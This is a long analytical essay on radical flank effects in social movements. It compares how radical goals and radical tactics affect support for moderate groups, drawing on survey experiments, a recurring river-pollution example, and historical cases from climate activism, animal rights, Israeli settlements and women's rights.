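The moderates' best choice depends on how the target would respond. If moderates have distanced themselves from the radicals, a weak target should concede, because refusing would strengthen the radicals. If they have stayed close to the radicals, the whole movement gains whatever a weak target does. Moderates can therefore expect to gain from a weak target either way, so their choice depends on whether they want the radicals to gain too.

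A strong target can defeat the whole movement, but would lose money and goodwill by repressing it. Satisfying the moderates alone usually means giving up less than satisfying everyone. If the target would lose more from repression than from satisfying the moderates, but less than from satisfying the whole movement, it will concede to moderates who have distanced themselves from the radicals and repress those who have not. In the river town, the company might pay for a filter to avoid a long fight with the protesters, but would rather fight than close the plant. The River Association will get its filter only if the managers believe that a filter would satisfy it.

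*Harmony in Discord* (Rooney, 2024), a thesis that applies Gupta's theory to the civil rights movement, summarises her account of the drawbacks of distancing for moderates and of concessions for the target. Moderates can condemn the radicals in public or show their difference by working through official channels, but they risk losing support within the movement. Concessions cost the target money and may also lose it the goodwill of its own supporters. Before any of this can happen, the target has to recognise that the movement contains more than one group, because a council that sees only "the river protesters" can't reward the moderates separately.

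The theory allows groups to differ in goals, tactics or both, but moderates probably lose more by distancing themselves from radicals when they differ in goals. The River Association would lose very little by promising never to hold a sit-in, but if it promised never to ask for closure, it might lose the members who privately hope for it. The game also gives the radicals no move, although in practice they can respond to a concession by stepping up their attacks, and a target that expects this has less reason to concede.

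### Weak flanks and strong flanks

The relative size of the two groups may also determine whether the effect is positive or negative. *Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper on the Israeli settlement movement, argues that weak radical flanks help their movements and strong ones harm them. A weak flank makes the movement's centre look moderate and lets it play good cop to the radicals' bad cop. The centre can also plausibly deny responsibility for what a few extremists do. When the flank is strong, denial is less believable, the movement's message becomes muddled and a backlash is more likely.

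The evidence comes from three periods of settlement in the West Bank, the Palestinian territory that Israel captured in 1967. According to the paper, weak flanks helped extend Israeli control from 1967 to 1983 and from 1997 onwards. A strong flank from 1990 to 1996 damaged the settlers' reputation and election prospects and hindered the spread of settlements.

Krause and Eiran describe how a weak flank could succeed. In 1968 Rabbi Moshe Levinger, later a leader of the settler group Gush Emunim, asked to hold a Passover meal in a hotel in Hebron. He and his companions then announced that they were staying. The government had been unwilling to approve a settlement there, but it was also unwilling to remove them. It ordered the army to protect them and later authorised the settlement of Kiryat Arba nearby. By Krause and Eiran's count, settlers founded 123 West Bank settlements without prior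 approval, and the state planned 106. In seven of the ten Palestinian districts, the first settlement was an unapproved one.

The comparison between periods is less convincing than the account of how individual settlements began. In 1992 the Israeli government pledged not to build new settlements, and the Oslo peace accords followed. Either could explain why settlement slowed in those years, although a strong flank may have helped bring that government to power. Krause and Eiran also study a different outcome from Haines. They measure territory gained for the movement, which the radicals wanted even more than the centre did. When a flank's settlement survived, both groups gained, so in Gupta's table the result counts as a stronger movement rather than a positive flank effect.

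The Tamil independence movement in Sri Lanka offers some further support. According to Belgioioso and colleagues, the moderate Tamil parties of the 1970s failed to organise an effective campaign for independence, and the armed Tamil Tigers displaced them. By the end of that decade the militants were no longer a fringe, and the government had no strong moderate organisation to make a deal with. The civil war that followed ended in 2009 with the Tigers' defeat.

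Still, a flank can be too weak to help. Conceding to moderates makes sense only if the radicals can make refusing worse than conceding. A company won't agree to spend £2 million, for example, because three people chained themselves to its gate for an hour. The most useful flank may therefore be one that can cause trouble but can't take over the movement, such as the ANC's armed wing in the 1980s.

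It is unclear whether this argument applies equally to goals and tactics, because Krause and Eiran define radicals by both forceful methods and maximal aims. Deniability mainly concerns tactics, since a government can disown an unauthorised settlement more easily than a territorial claim it shares. The danger of a takeover matters most when radicals and moderates have different goals. If the radicals want only what the moderates want, a concession to whichever group is in charge could still end the dispute.

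## What happened when experiments varied goals and tactics separately?

To separate goals from tactics, Simpson and colleagues invented animal rights organisations for their first experiment and climate organisations for their second. In each experiment, they wrote four descriptions of one organisation, randomly assigned each participant to read one, and then asked everyone about a second, milder organisation whose description never changed. If readers of one version liked the second organisation more than other readers did, by more than chance would explain, the difference must have come from what they had read about the first.

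Using an invented flank also helps researchers avoid mistaking the order of events. In a real movement, a small group may turn to sabotage because a moderate rival is getting all the attention. A historian who found sabotage alongside a thriving moderate group might credit the sabotage for the moderates' success, even though the success came first. Simpson and colleagues think this may be one reason earlier studies disagree.

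### Four versions of a flank

The animal rights study had 1,116 American participants, with equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and Independents. They came from Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. In the version with moderate goals, the flank was called Americans Against Animal Cruelty. It wanted better conditions on factory farms and encouraged people to eat less meat and to buy it from farms certified as cruelty-free. In the version with radical goals, the flank was called No Animals for Food and wanted people to stop eating animals and using animal products.

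The flank with moderate tactics held peaceful marches and teach-ins. The flank with radical tactics blocked traffic, kept people out of meat producers' offices, and poured the blood and entrails of slaughtered animals over streets and delivery trucks. Some of its activists also advocated violence against farmers and meat producers. Each set of goals appeared with each set of tactics, so some participants read about a group that wanted to abolish meat but used moderate tactics, and others about a group that wanted better farms but used radical tactics.

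All participants then read about People Against Cruelty to Animals, a group that demonstrated outside farms and company headquarters with singing, chanting and speeches. They rated on seven-point scales how radical the group seemed, how much they identified with it and how much they supported it.

The climate study had 1,656 participants from the same panel and used 100-point scales. The flank, Climate Action Today, wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either held marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The milder organisation, Global Warming Warning, educated the public, lobbied, petitioned and demonstrated peacefully.

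These are the average ratings of the milder organisation in each study, depending on which flank participants had read about:

| Flank | Animal study: identification | Animal study: support | Climate study: identification | Climate study: support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate goals and tactics | 3.89 | 4.90 | 52.55 | 68.44 |
| Radical tactics only | 4.36 | 5.32 | 58.19 | 73.52 |
| Radical goals only | 4.28 | 5.12 | 55.01 | 70.19 |
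| Radical goals and tactics | 4.52 | 5.17 | 59.81 | 72.80 |

Averaged over both kinds of goals, radical tactics raised support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal study and from 69.31 to 73.15 in the climate study. Both positive radical flank effects are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). If 100 participants were ranked by their support for the moderates, a change of that size would move the person in the middle up five or six places. In the climate study, radical tactics also raised participants' average willingness to sign the moderates' petition or attend their event from 48.88 to 53.13.

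Radical goals raised support by 0.04 points in the animal study and by about half a point in the climate study, and chance could easily explain either increase. Simpson and colleagues concluded that tactics mattered for flank effects and goals did not. Before the climate study, they had registered predictions of both positive and negative effects, for goals as well as tactics, because earlier research was divided.

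Republicans supported the moderate groups less than Democrats did, but both responded to the flank in the same way. Simpson and colleagues found this notable because one might expect Republicans to use a violent flank as a reason to condemn the whole movement.

The benefit seems to have gone to the moderate organisation rather than to its cause. In the animal study, the flank's tactics had no effect on broader measures such as how likely people were to eat less meat. In the climate study, radical tactics helped the moderates without reducing support for climate policies.

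### How radical tactics helped

Simpson and colleagues explain the gain by a contrast effect, and the ratings are consistent with this. When the climate flank threw stones, participants rated Global Warming Warning's tactics as less radical (14.94 rather than 19.14). They also rated its goals as less radical (19.05 rather than 23.15), although the stones had nothing to do with its goals. They identified with the group more as well (59.02 rather than 53.78).

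The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, to connect these changes to support. In the climate study, they estimated that between 0.61 and 1.92 points of the 3.84-point rise in support came from people seeing the moderates as milder and then identifying with them more. Other routes, such as people identifying more with the moderates without first seeing them as milder, would have to account for the rest.

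But the researchers randomized only the flank's description. They measured identification without manipulating it, so participants may have identified with the moderates because they already supported them. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite a longitudinal study in which identification and support influenced each other, but identification had the stronger effect.

They also asked participants how much support they thought other people would give the moderates. Radical tactics raised this estimate, and that increase accounted for a gain of between 5.50 and 9.05 points in participants' own support, more than the whole effect. The remaining effect of radical tactics must therefore have been negative, by roughly three points. Simpson and colleagues take this as a sign of assimilation, with people thinking slightly worse of the moderates because of the stone-throwers, though other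 influences outweighed this. This is the only hint of a negative flank effect in either study, and it may not be real. People often assume that others share their views, and if participants did so here, their own support partly shaped their guesses about other people's.

### The cost to the flank

In the animal study, radical tactics reduced support for the radical flank itself from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain.

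Radical goals reduced support for the flank and identification with it even more than radical tactics did. With radical goals, support fell from 4.46 to 2.53. Identification fell from 3.37 to 2.08 with radical goals and from 3.11 to 2.30 with radical tactics. In the climate study, radical goals and radical tactics also each strongly reduced support for the flank, identification with it and willingness to act on its behalf.

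A group that demanded an end to meat lost twice as much support as one that threw entrails, and the moderates gained almost nothing from its loss. Participants had clearly noticed the radical goal and disliked it, so it is harder to argue that the goal failed to help the moderates simply because nobody paid attention to it.

### Were the goals as radical as the tactics?

A comparison of goals and tactics is fair only if the radical goals were about as radical as the radical tactics. Participants rated both:

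| How radical the flank seemed | Moderate version | Radical version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals, animal study (7-point scale) | 3.18 | 5.48 | 2.30 |
| Tactics, animal study (7-point scale) | 2.43 | 5.77 | 3.34 |
| Goals, climate study (100-point scale) | 40.02 | 66.07 | 26.05 |
| Tactics, climate study (100-point scale) | 25.89 | 72.37 | 46.48 |

Simpson and colleagues report these ratings to show that both manipulations worked. They do not compare the two manipulations' strength, but the tactics one was much stronger in both studies, and a stronger manipulation should have a larger effect.

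We can use their figures to estimate how much this matters. Suppose that, for each point of perceived radicalness, goals help the moderates exactly as much as tactics do. In the climate study, the radical goals should then have raised support by

3.84 × 26.05 ÷ 46.48 ≈ 2.2 points.

They actually raised it by about 0.5 points, but the margin of error is about 2.7 points either way, so the data are compatible with a true effect of 2.2 points. In the animal study, the expected rise was 0.16 points and the actual rise was 0.04, with a margin of error of 0.2.

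If we combine the two studies and ignore the difference in strength, radical tactics helped the moderates more than radical goals did, by about 0.12 standard deviations. Chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. Adjusting for strength cuts the gap roughly in half, and chance would produce the smaller gap about 14% of the time. So the experiments give fair evidence that these particular tactics helped more than these particular goals, but they don't show that goals have no effect.

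A good reply to this objection is that the goals in the animal study were the stronger manipulation when measured by the damage to the flank itself. If moderates gain whenever people dislike the radicals, No Animals for Food should have helped them a lot. Perhaps the effect depends on why people dislike the radicals. People who eat meat may dislike a group that wants to take it away without thinking the group so extreme that everyone else seems reasonable by comparison.

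The table also shows why the goals manipulation was weaker. In the climate study, the radical versions of goals and tactics had similar scores, 66 and 72, but the moderate version of the goals, a 15-year phase-out of fossil fuels, already scored 40. The goals of the moderate group, Global Warming Warning, scored about 21, so every participant read about a flank whose goals seemed clearly more radical than the moderates'. The flank's moderate tactics, marches and teach-ins, scored only 26, compared with about 17 for the moderates' own tactics, so the contrast in tactics was large only in the radical version, which involved stones. If most of a flank's effect comes from the first step away from the moderates, the experiment was poorly suited to detecting an effect of goals.

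The moderates' demands were also not very specific. People Against Cruelty to Animals wanted to raise awareness, and Global Warming Warning wanted to educate the public and develop good practice. In the river town, a demand to close the plant makes a filter look cheap, but only if the moderates are asking for a filter. A fairer test of goals would have given Global Warming Warning a specific demand, such as a modest carbon tax, and then measured whether people found the tax more reasonable after reading about a group that wanted to end fossil fuels within a year.

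### Signs that goals did matter

In the animal study, radical goals raised identification with the moderates from 4.13 to 4.40 (p = 0.011), which does not fit the conclusion that only tactics matter. Radical tactics raised it only slightly more, from 4.09 to 4.44. For each point of perceived radicalness, goals raised identification slightly more than tactics did. Radical goals also changed how much support participants thought the moderates had from other people.

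Simpson and colleagues report both effects but say in their discussion that tactics mattered consistently and goals did not. In the climate study, radical goals raised identification by two points, compared with five for radical tactics, and the two-point rise could be due to chance. In their theory, identification is the last step before support, so anything that raises it should eventually raise support a little too. The goals may have had a real effect, but the rise in support was too small for a study of this size to detect.

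The averages may also combine two opposite effects. When the flank used moderate tactics, radical goals raised support for the moderates by 0.22 points in the animal study and by 1.75 in the climate study. When the flank used radical tactics, radical goals lowered that support by 0.15 and 0.72. It is suggestive that both studies found this pattern, but neither reliably shows that the effect of goals depends on tactics (p = 0.064 and 0.366). If the pattern is real, a peaceful group that wants to abolish meat slightly increases support for the moderates, while a group that makes the same demand and throws entrails slightly reduces it.

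### What the participants did not see

Every participant read about two organisations, so no one read about the moderate group alone. The experiments therefore compare a radical flank with a moderate one, although Simpson and colleagues write about the effect of a radical flank's presence. Suppose people who had read only about Global Warming Warning would have given it 75 points. Both flanks would then have hurt it, but the radical one would have hurt it less. This could happen if people who have just approved of one sensible climate group see less need for another. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preregistered experiment with 8,001 French participants, included a control condition and found no evidence that extreme tactics helped a more moderate group.

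The short gap between the two descriptions may favour contrast. The experiments also left out the arguments that usually surround a protest. The moderates did not condemn the radicals, and no politician or newspaper tried to link the two groups. Simpson and colleagues expect that condemnation would have strengthened the contrast and that a successful effort to link the groups would have weakened or even reversed it. *They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment, supports the first expectation, because the radical flank helped the moderates only if the moderates distanced themselves from it.

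"Radical tactics" in these studies also covers several things. The animal flank blocked traffic, poured blood on trucks and had members who advocated violence. The climate flank damaged property and threw bottles. No version contained only a blockade, so the results can't show whether a blockade alone would have helped the moderates, hurt them or done nothing. They also can't show what effect a hunger strike would have.

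It is a little surprising that such a violent bundle helped at all, because a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen (summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*) concluded that a negative flank effect seems more likely when violence is involved. Perhaps a sentence about stones hitting a stranger's car is easier to disregard than a week of television footage. The participants also had a separate name and description for each group, which is more help in telling groups apart than most newspaper readers get.

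### Actions and words

Simpson and colleagues suspect that tactics had more effect because "actions speak louder than words", at least for people outside the movement. Groups often write their mission statements carefully to make a good impression, so an outsider judging how extreme a group is may rely more on what it does, such as staging a blockade. The researchers suggest that others test this explanation, and they don't claim it would hold for committed activists, who may read mission statements closely.

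Their own figures count against the simplest form of this explanation. If participants had discounted the flank's words, their support would not have fallen so much when it called for abolishing meat. A narrower version could still be right, though neither experiment tested it. People may use a group's stated goals to decide whether they like that group, and the movement's actions to decide how extreme a protest group has to be before it counts as radical.

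Outside an experiment, people may guess a group's tactics from its goals, or the reverse, so Simpson and colleagues suggest that future studies describe only one of the two. Their participants knew that the peaceful version of No Animals for Food held teach-ins, but someone who hears only that a group wants to abolish meat may assume that it breaks windows. That assumption could produce the contrast that the goal alone did not.

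News coverage can also leave out the goals. Hendrik Meyer and colleagues, whose research the University of Hamburg article also describes, compared how the German media covered two climate groups. Reports on Fridays for Future, known for its school strikes, usually presented its demands, while reports on Last Generation, whose members glued themselves to roads, focused mainly on extremism and criminality. Readers of the Last Generation reports would learn a lot about what the group did but might have to guess what it wanted. If so, tactics may dominate real flank effects even more than they did in the experiments, because people hear more about them.

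Simpson and colleagues conclude from their results that moderates may benefit from calling attention to flanks that differ from them mainly in tactics. This goes further than the evidence, which is a gain of 0.14 standard deviations among people who never heard the other side's arguments. A moderate group that publicised a rival's stone-throwing would also remind people that the two groups belong to the same movement.

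### Violence and extremist beliefs in Germany

The political scientist Philippe Joly ran an experiment on a similar question and found an effect in the opposite direction. Some scholars define a radical flank by extremist beliefs and others by violence, and Joly suggests in *Extremist Beliefs, Violent Tactics, or Both?* that their conflicting results reflect this difference. He described protests against the government's COVID-19 restrictions to a nationally representative sample of Germans, varying whether right-wing extremists were among the protesters and whether a radical faction used violence. He also tested whether photographs changed reactions to the extremists.

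Joly measured feelings towards the protesters, sympathy for their demands, and support for banning future demonstrations by the same group. Violence made people feel worse about the protesters and more willing to ban their demonstrations. The presence of right-wing extremists had no significant effect, nor did it significantly change the effect of violence.

Both experiments found that tactics had a clearer effect than goals, but the effect was negative in Joly's and positive in Simpson and colleagues'. The main reason is probably that they asked about different people. Joly asked about the protesters as a whole, including the violent ones, while Simpson and colleagues asked their American participants to rate a separate organisation that had not thrown anything.

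The American data show how much this matters. Suppose that participants in the animal study had given a single rating to "the animal rights movement", and that it was the average of their ratings of the two groups. Support would then have been

(3.94 + 5.01) ÷ 2 ≈ 4.48 when the flank was peaceful, and
(2.99 + 5.25) ÷ 2 = 4.12 when it was not.

Radical tactics raised the moderates' score by 0.24 points but lowered the flank's by 0.95. A question about the whole movement would have combined the two changes, so the same opinions would have produced a negative effect of radical tactics.

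Strictly speaking, Joly did not measure a radical flank effect, because he did not ask about the moderates separately. His third outcome, support for a ban on future demonstrations, comes closest, since a ban would stop the peaceful protesters along with the violent ones. Greater support for a ban therefore threatens the moderates, whatever people think of them. The peaceful and violent protesters were also part of the same crowd, which makes assimilation more likely.

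But the different measures can't explain the result for beliefs. If we average the American ratings in the same way, radical goals lower support for the movement from 4.79 to 3.84, a much larger fall than radical tactics cause. By that pattern, extremists should have greatly reduced support for the German protesters, but they had no significant effect.

One explanation is that extremist beliefs are not the same as radical goals. A right-wing extremist at a march against lockdowns may want the same thing as the other marchers, an end to the restrictions. Observers who see him there learn about his ideology, which Chenoweth and Schock list separately from the amount of change a group seeks. No Animals for Food, by contrast, demanded far more than anyone else in its movement. Joly therefore tested something closer to guilt by association than to the effect of a larger demand.

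Respondents may also have assumed that extremists were present in every version. German newspapers had reported on right-wing extremists at these protests since 2020, when some demonstrators ran up the steps of the parliament building in Berlin. If people already associated the movement with the far right, they would have learned little from one more sentence about it, but violence at a particular march would still have been news to them. A modest effect can also fail to reach statistical significance.

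*Extremist Beliefs, Violent Tactics, or Both?* has not had the same scrutiny as the American experiments. Joly presented it at a political science conference in Innsbruck in August 2022, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *Philippe Joly und Thorsten Faas bei der ECPR General Conference* (2022). The university's page *Dr. Philippe Joly* does not include it in his list of publications, which runs to 2024. *Setting limits to tolerance*, another large German survey experiment, provides some independent support for his finding on violence. It varied whether a group was left-wing, right-wing or religious, and found that people were especially ready to limit tolerance when a group had violent intentions. However, it measured tolerance of the group itself, so it does not show how such a group affects moderates.

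Later experiments have mostly varied tactics but not goals. *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) compared a climate demonstration in a park with one that blocked the street. *Do Words Matter* (Testori, 2026) varied how activists behaved and the tone in which the media described them. The focus on tactics is understandable, since the 2022 results made them look more promising to study. But the finding that goals do not matter therefore still rests on two experiments that manipulated goals more weakly than tactics.

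## What do radical goals do when the tactics are conventional?

A group can make a radical demand without breaking any rules. Close the Plant could give up its sit-ins and campaign for closure only through letters, petitions and council elections. Any effect on the River Association would then have to come from the demand itself.

Many people in politics think such a demand helps. Russell Train, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency in the 1970s, thanked God for David Brower, a combative former head of the Sierra Club. "He makes it so easy for the rest of us to be reasonable," Train said, as quoted in The Conversation.

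### How a larger demand could help

The best-known argument concerns the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. It is named after Joseph Overton, an American policy analyst. On this view, people who keep defending an idea outside the range can stretch the range to include it. Once the river town has spent a year arguing about closing the plant, a filter is no longer the most extreme proposal.

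A related argument applies even if no one finds closure acceptable. Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* compares it to selling drinks at a cinema, where an absurdly big "large" makes the medium look sensible. The shopkeeper may think closing the plant is ridiculous, but she now sees the filter as the middle option. The two arguments lead to different predictions. More people should be willing to consider closure if the range of acceptable policies has widened, but support for closure need not change if the filter has merely become the middle option.

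According to the Center for New Liberalism's *The Myth of the Overton Window*, some activists propose extreme policies so that the eventual compromise will land in the "middle". Psychologists call this anchoring, because the first figure proposed pulls later ones towards it. Usually the same party opens high and then settles for less. In a flank effect, Close the Plant would provide the anchor while the River Association kept asking for a filter. The plant's managers might then offer a good filter instead of a cheap one. This works only if they take the anchor seriously, and they may ignore a demand that has no chance of success.

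### How it could hurt

A flank that only writes letters doesn't cost the plant any output or security. It threatens the plant only if it might eventually win. We can write the managers' condition for conceding to the moderates as

c < (q₀ − q₁) × L

where c is the cost of the concession, L is the cost of losing to the radicals, and q₀ and q₁ are the chances of losing to them without and with the concession.

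Suppose a filter costs £2 million and closure would cost £60 million. The managers think there is a 10% chance that the council will order closure. If they expect a filter to satisfy enough residents to cut that chance to 5%, it saves them an expected £3 million, which is more than its price, so they should fit it. But if they fear that a filter would get the council used to giving the plant orders, and so raise the chance of closure to 12%, it costs them an expected £1.2 million on top of its price. They will then fight the filter harder than if nobody had mentioned closure.

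A radical demand can also make both a group and its moderate allies look unreasonable. tlevin argues this in *tlevin's shortform*, in a post about AI policy, where some groups now demand a ban. Winning a small change, tlevin argues, instead makes the ideal policy seem a smaller step. This is the same stepping-stone process that the managers fear, but here it helps the advocates. tlevin bases the argument on an impression of how effective groups in Washington work, and knows of little systematic evidence either way.

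There is better evidence that radical goals reduce support for those who hold them. *The Causal Effect of Candidate Extremity on Citizens’ Preferences* (2024) reports experiments in several countries in which people chose between invented candidates with randomly varied features. Being extreme cut a candidate's support by 16 percentage points on average. People penalised extreme positions and an extreme rhetorical style independently, even in candidates from their own party. Running for office is a conventional tactic, so radicals don't avoid unpopularity by using conventional tactics. The experiments did not test how running beside an extreme candidate affects a moderate.

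### Extreme proposals in surveys

Simpson and colleagues found only weak signs that a flank's goals help a moderate organisation, but the organisation in their study had no specific demand. Six survey experiments with American respondents came closer to the situation in the river town. Respondents saw several policies on an issue, including a moderate liberal one and a moderate conservative one. Some also saw an extreme policy on one side, and in the last study some saw extreme policies on both sides.

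An extreme policy made the moderate policy on its own side look more centrist, and support for that moderate policy rose. The explanation is that people prefer the policy that seems closer to their own position. It can be measured as

D = |M − x| − |N − x|

where x is a person's own position, M is where she places the moderate liberal policy and N is where she places the moderate conservative one. If D is negative, the liberal policy seems closer to her.

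Suppose that the scale runs from 0 (most liberal) to 100 (most conservative), and that a voter at 50 places the two policies at 30 and 65. The liberal policy is 20 points from her and the conservative one is 15, so D is 20 − 15 = 5 and she prefers the conservative policy. She then hears about a far more liberal proposal, and now places the moderate liberal policy at 38. D becomes 12 − 15 = −3, so she now prefers the liberal policy. A voter at 10 would have preferred the liberal policy anyway, and a voter at 90 still prefers the conservative one. The effect therefore depends on there being enough voters near the middle.

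There was no sign that the extreme proposals changed respondents' own positions on the issues. This fits the cinema drinks example better than the Overton window. A proposal for a filter can gain support because it looks moderate, even if nobody has become more willing to close the plant.

These experiments held tactics constant because they involved no protesters. But they measured support for policies, and an organisation may gain nothing when its policy becomes more popular. The size of the effect is also uncertain. It differed between samples, perhaps because respondents from Mechanical Turk were more liberal or read more carefully. Nobody warned respondents that the moderate policy was a step towards the extreme one.

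Another experiment compared a message promoting green growth with one promoting degrowth, the idea that rich economies should produce and consume less. The degrowth message made people more likely to choose degrowth, or indifference to growth, in a question about growth and the environment. But the green growth message produced more support for environmental policies. Each person read only one message, so the experiment did not test a flank effect. It still gives some reason for caution, because it shows that a radical appeal can increase support for a radical goal and yet do less for practical measures than a milder appeal.

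### A larger demand in American health care

The American debate about health insurance is a rough real-world counterpart to these surveys. Medicare for All would replace most private insurance with a single government plan. The more modest public option would let people choose a government plan or keep a private one. Senator Bernie Sanders promoted Medicare for All with conventional tactics, introducing bills and running for president.

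The Center for New Liberalism points out that the public option was once a radical proposal but looks moderate beside Medicare for All. During the 2009–2010 debate over Barack Obama's health reform, progressive groups backed the public option because they thought it would be easier to win than a single public insurer. Opponents still treated it as the epitome of socialism, and it failed. By 2020 it was the compromise position of Joe Biden, the Democratic nominee. After Bernie Sanders lost the nomination, Medicare for All dropped out of the debate, and the public option disappeared from discussion too, according to an opinion article in the socialist magazine Jacobin (2025).

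This is what one would expect if Medicare for All had been making the public option look moderate. But Biden also took office with an evenly divided Senate and during a pandemic, either of which could have pushed the public option aside. Medicare for All had also alarmed opponents. Jacobin describes health companies hiring lobbyists in response to it, and those lobbyists could also work against a public option. In any case, the public option came to look more moderate, but Congress did not pass it.

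The events of 2009 and 2010 also count against a simple version of the stepping-stone argument. Reformers had chosen the smaller demand, and opponents still called the bill a "government takeover". Moderates may face this accusation whether or not anybody prominent is asking for more, although a prominent radical makes the accusation easier to believe.

### Divestment in the newspapers

The most detailed study of a radical goal's effect on public debate concerns the American environmentalist Bill McKibben. In 2012 he called the fossil fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One", and his organisation 350.org began urging universities to sell their shares in it. Climate activists had tended to ask for limits on carbon across all industries, without singling one out as an enemy. Five years later, only a limited number of institutions had sold their shares, and the campaign had had little apparent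 effect on the companies' stock prices.

Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman looked instead for what Vox (2017) called a "McKibben Effect" on the climate debate. They used text analysis software to map how actors and issues were connected in about 42,000 articles that 300 newspapers published from 2011 to 2015, and tracked which issues moved towards the centre of the map. The University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate* reports that scores for traditionally liberal climate issues rose by 97% on average, and the score for a carbon tax by 134%.

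Schifeling and Hoffman also traced McKibben's message into the business press, where it became a warning about "stranded assets", investments that would lose their value if the world stopped burning fossil fuels. Investors, insurance companies and the governor of the Bank of England took up the warning. Financial language made an idea with radical implications respectable to people who would never have joined a student campaign.

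These figures measure discussion, so an article attacking a carbon tax could bring the subject closer to the centre of the debate, just as one praising it could. More coverage did not lead to a new policy even in fairly liberal Washington State, where voters rejected carbon charges in 2016 and 2018.

It is also unclear how much of the change was due to McKibben. Hoffman says that few journalists had been writing about cap-and-trade, a system of tradable emission permits, before the campaign. That seems inconsistent with the House of Representatives passing a cap-and-trade bill in 2009. The bill failed in the Senate the following year, so the study begins when attention to the subject was low and could recover. Hurricane Sandy, which struck New York in October 2012, and preparations for the 2015 Paris climate conference may have contributed to the change. Experts also influenced McKibben,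 whose 2012 article used figures from a 2011 report on unburnable carbon by Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank.

The tactics did not stay constant either. Asking a university to sell shares is conventional, but McKibben also helped lead the protests against the Keystone XL oil pipeline. Police arrested more than 1,200 people, including him, outside the White House in 2011. *Strategic Gestures in Bill McKibben's Climate Change Rhetoric* treats such acts of resistance as part of the same strategy as his speeches and writing. Newspaper readers read about both the divestment campaign and the protests, along with some very hostile language about the fossil fuel industry.

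Schifeling and Hoffman suggest that a position can be too radical to have much effect. Naomi Klein's book *This Changes Everything*, which blames capitalism for the climate crisis, had far less influence in their data. Her goal could explain this, but the book also appeared only in September 2014 and was not an organised campaign on hundreds of campuses.

### Women's rights and the law

*Are You One of Those Women?* studies the Texas women's movement, where the outcome is firmer than newspaper coverage. The moderates won an amendment to the state constitution, which voters approved in November 1972. According to the study, the moderates' public break with more radical women helped to open a political system that had been largely closed to them.

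This is close to what Freeman thought had happened to feminist groups nationally, and it has the same weakness. By then, women's liberation was famous for both its demands and its protests, such as the one at the 1968 Miss America pageant. A legislator relieved to meet a businesswoman in a suit may have had either in mind. Public opinion was also changing quickly. Congress sent a federal Equal Rights Amendment to the states in March 1972, and Texas ratified it within days.

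The nineteenth-century campaign for married women's property rights comes closer to isolating the effect of radical goals. In most states, a husband controlled what his wife owned. Early American feminists asked for property rights together with much larger changes, including the vote, and they relied mainly on petitions, speeches and conventions. Lawmakers saw letting a wife keep her inheritance as moderate compared with those larger demands, and they granted it partly to steer feminists away from the other changes. Campaigners helped by linking property reform to beliefs that lawmakers already held.

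Tactics were nearly constant here, and the outcome was legislation. However, the women who demanded the vote were often the same ones who wanted property rights, so this looks more like a negotiator opening high than a moderate faction gaining from a separate flank. The demand for the vote also can't explain all the laws, because New York passed its first broad act in April 1848, three months before the women's rights convention at Seneca Falls made that demand. It better explains the state's stronger act of 1860, which gave wives control of their own wages.

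### Radical arguments in moderate organisations

A radical flank might also change what moderates ask for. Dillard studied this possibility in *The rhetorical dimensions of radical flank effects*, a dissertation on the Humane Society of the United States and the Sierra Club. Both organisations kept introducing new arguments to ask the public to accept more change, although some scholars expect old organisations to settle into the status quo.

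Dillard compared the moderates' campaign materials from 1970 to 2000, before and after the arrival of two groups that were more radical, People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) and Earth First!. The moderates had broadly accepted the existing relationship between humans and nature, while the radicals wanted people to see animals or the earth as having the same kind of value as humans. If the radicals' challenge to human superiority began to appear in the moderates' leaflets after 1980, the moderates may have adopted it from the radicals.

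A comparison like this can show that the radicals expressed an idea before the moderates did, but not that the radicals influenced the moderates. Faunalytics' *The Rhetorical Dimensions Of Radical Flank Effects*, a summary of the dissertation, notes that Dillard did not set out to establish causation and examined changes in ideology but not in tactics. Earth First! also blockaded logging roads and drove spikes into trees, so its tactics, as well as its ideas, could have influenced the Sierra Club. The study measured language, donations and membership, but not policy outcomes.

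The Sierra Club is one example of a moderate group raising its demands. In 1996 its members voted to oppose all commercial logging on federal land, a position that had once belonged to the radicals. Dave Foreman, a founder of Earth First!, had joined the club's board the year before. But Congress had also just exempted some logging from environmental laws, which might have angered the members enough to vote this way without his influence.

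If moderates adopt radical arguments, flank effects become harder to classify. Suppose the River Association starts asking for closure and half its donors leave. The Association is worse off as an organisation and has lost some of the contrast with radicals that made it look reasonable, but the demand for closure has gained a respectable supporter.

Rohlinger found that anti-abortion moderates could gain from extreme rhetoric but had to distance themselves from violence, which suggests that a radical flank's usefulness may be limited by its tactics. Extremists murdered seven people in attacks on abortion providers between 1993 and 1998, while the movement's aim of ending abortion stayed much the same, so a change in goals is unlikely to explain the moderates' trouble. However, this evidence is about how organisations positioned themselves, and it concerns extreme rhetoric rather than extreme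 goals.

### Effects through officials and experts

Surveys of the public could miss much of this. The central banker who warned about stranded assets needed only to think that some oil reserves might lose their value, whether or not he liked 350.org or identified with it. A lawmaker in 1860 could vote for women's property rights because he feared the demand for suffrage, even if his opinion of feminists never improved. Such effects may also take years, while survey respondents usually answer within minutes of reading about the radical proposal.

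Hunger, Saldivia Gonzatti and Siebler note that most research on flank effects measures either citizens' opinions or the outcomes of protest, such as policy success. Neither measure shows how an official or an expert came to change position. Learning that requires watching people inside institutions. For *The Radical Flank Effect and Cross-occupational Collaboration for Technology Development*, Truelove and Kellogg (2017) spent 12 months studying a power struggle among the staff of an American car-sharing company, and found a radical flank effect that a public opinion poll would not have detected.

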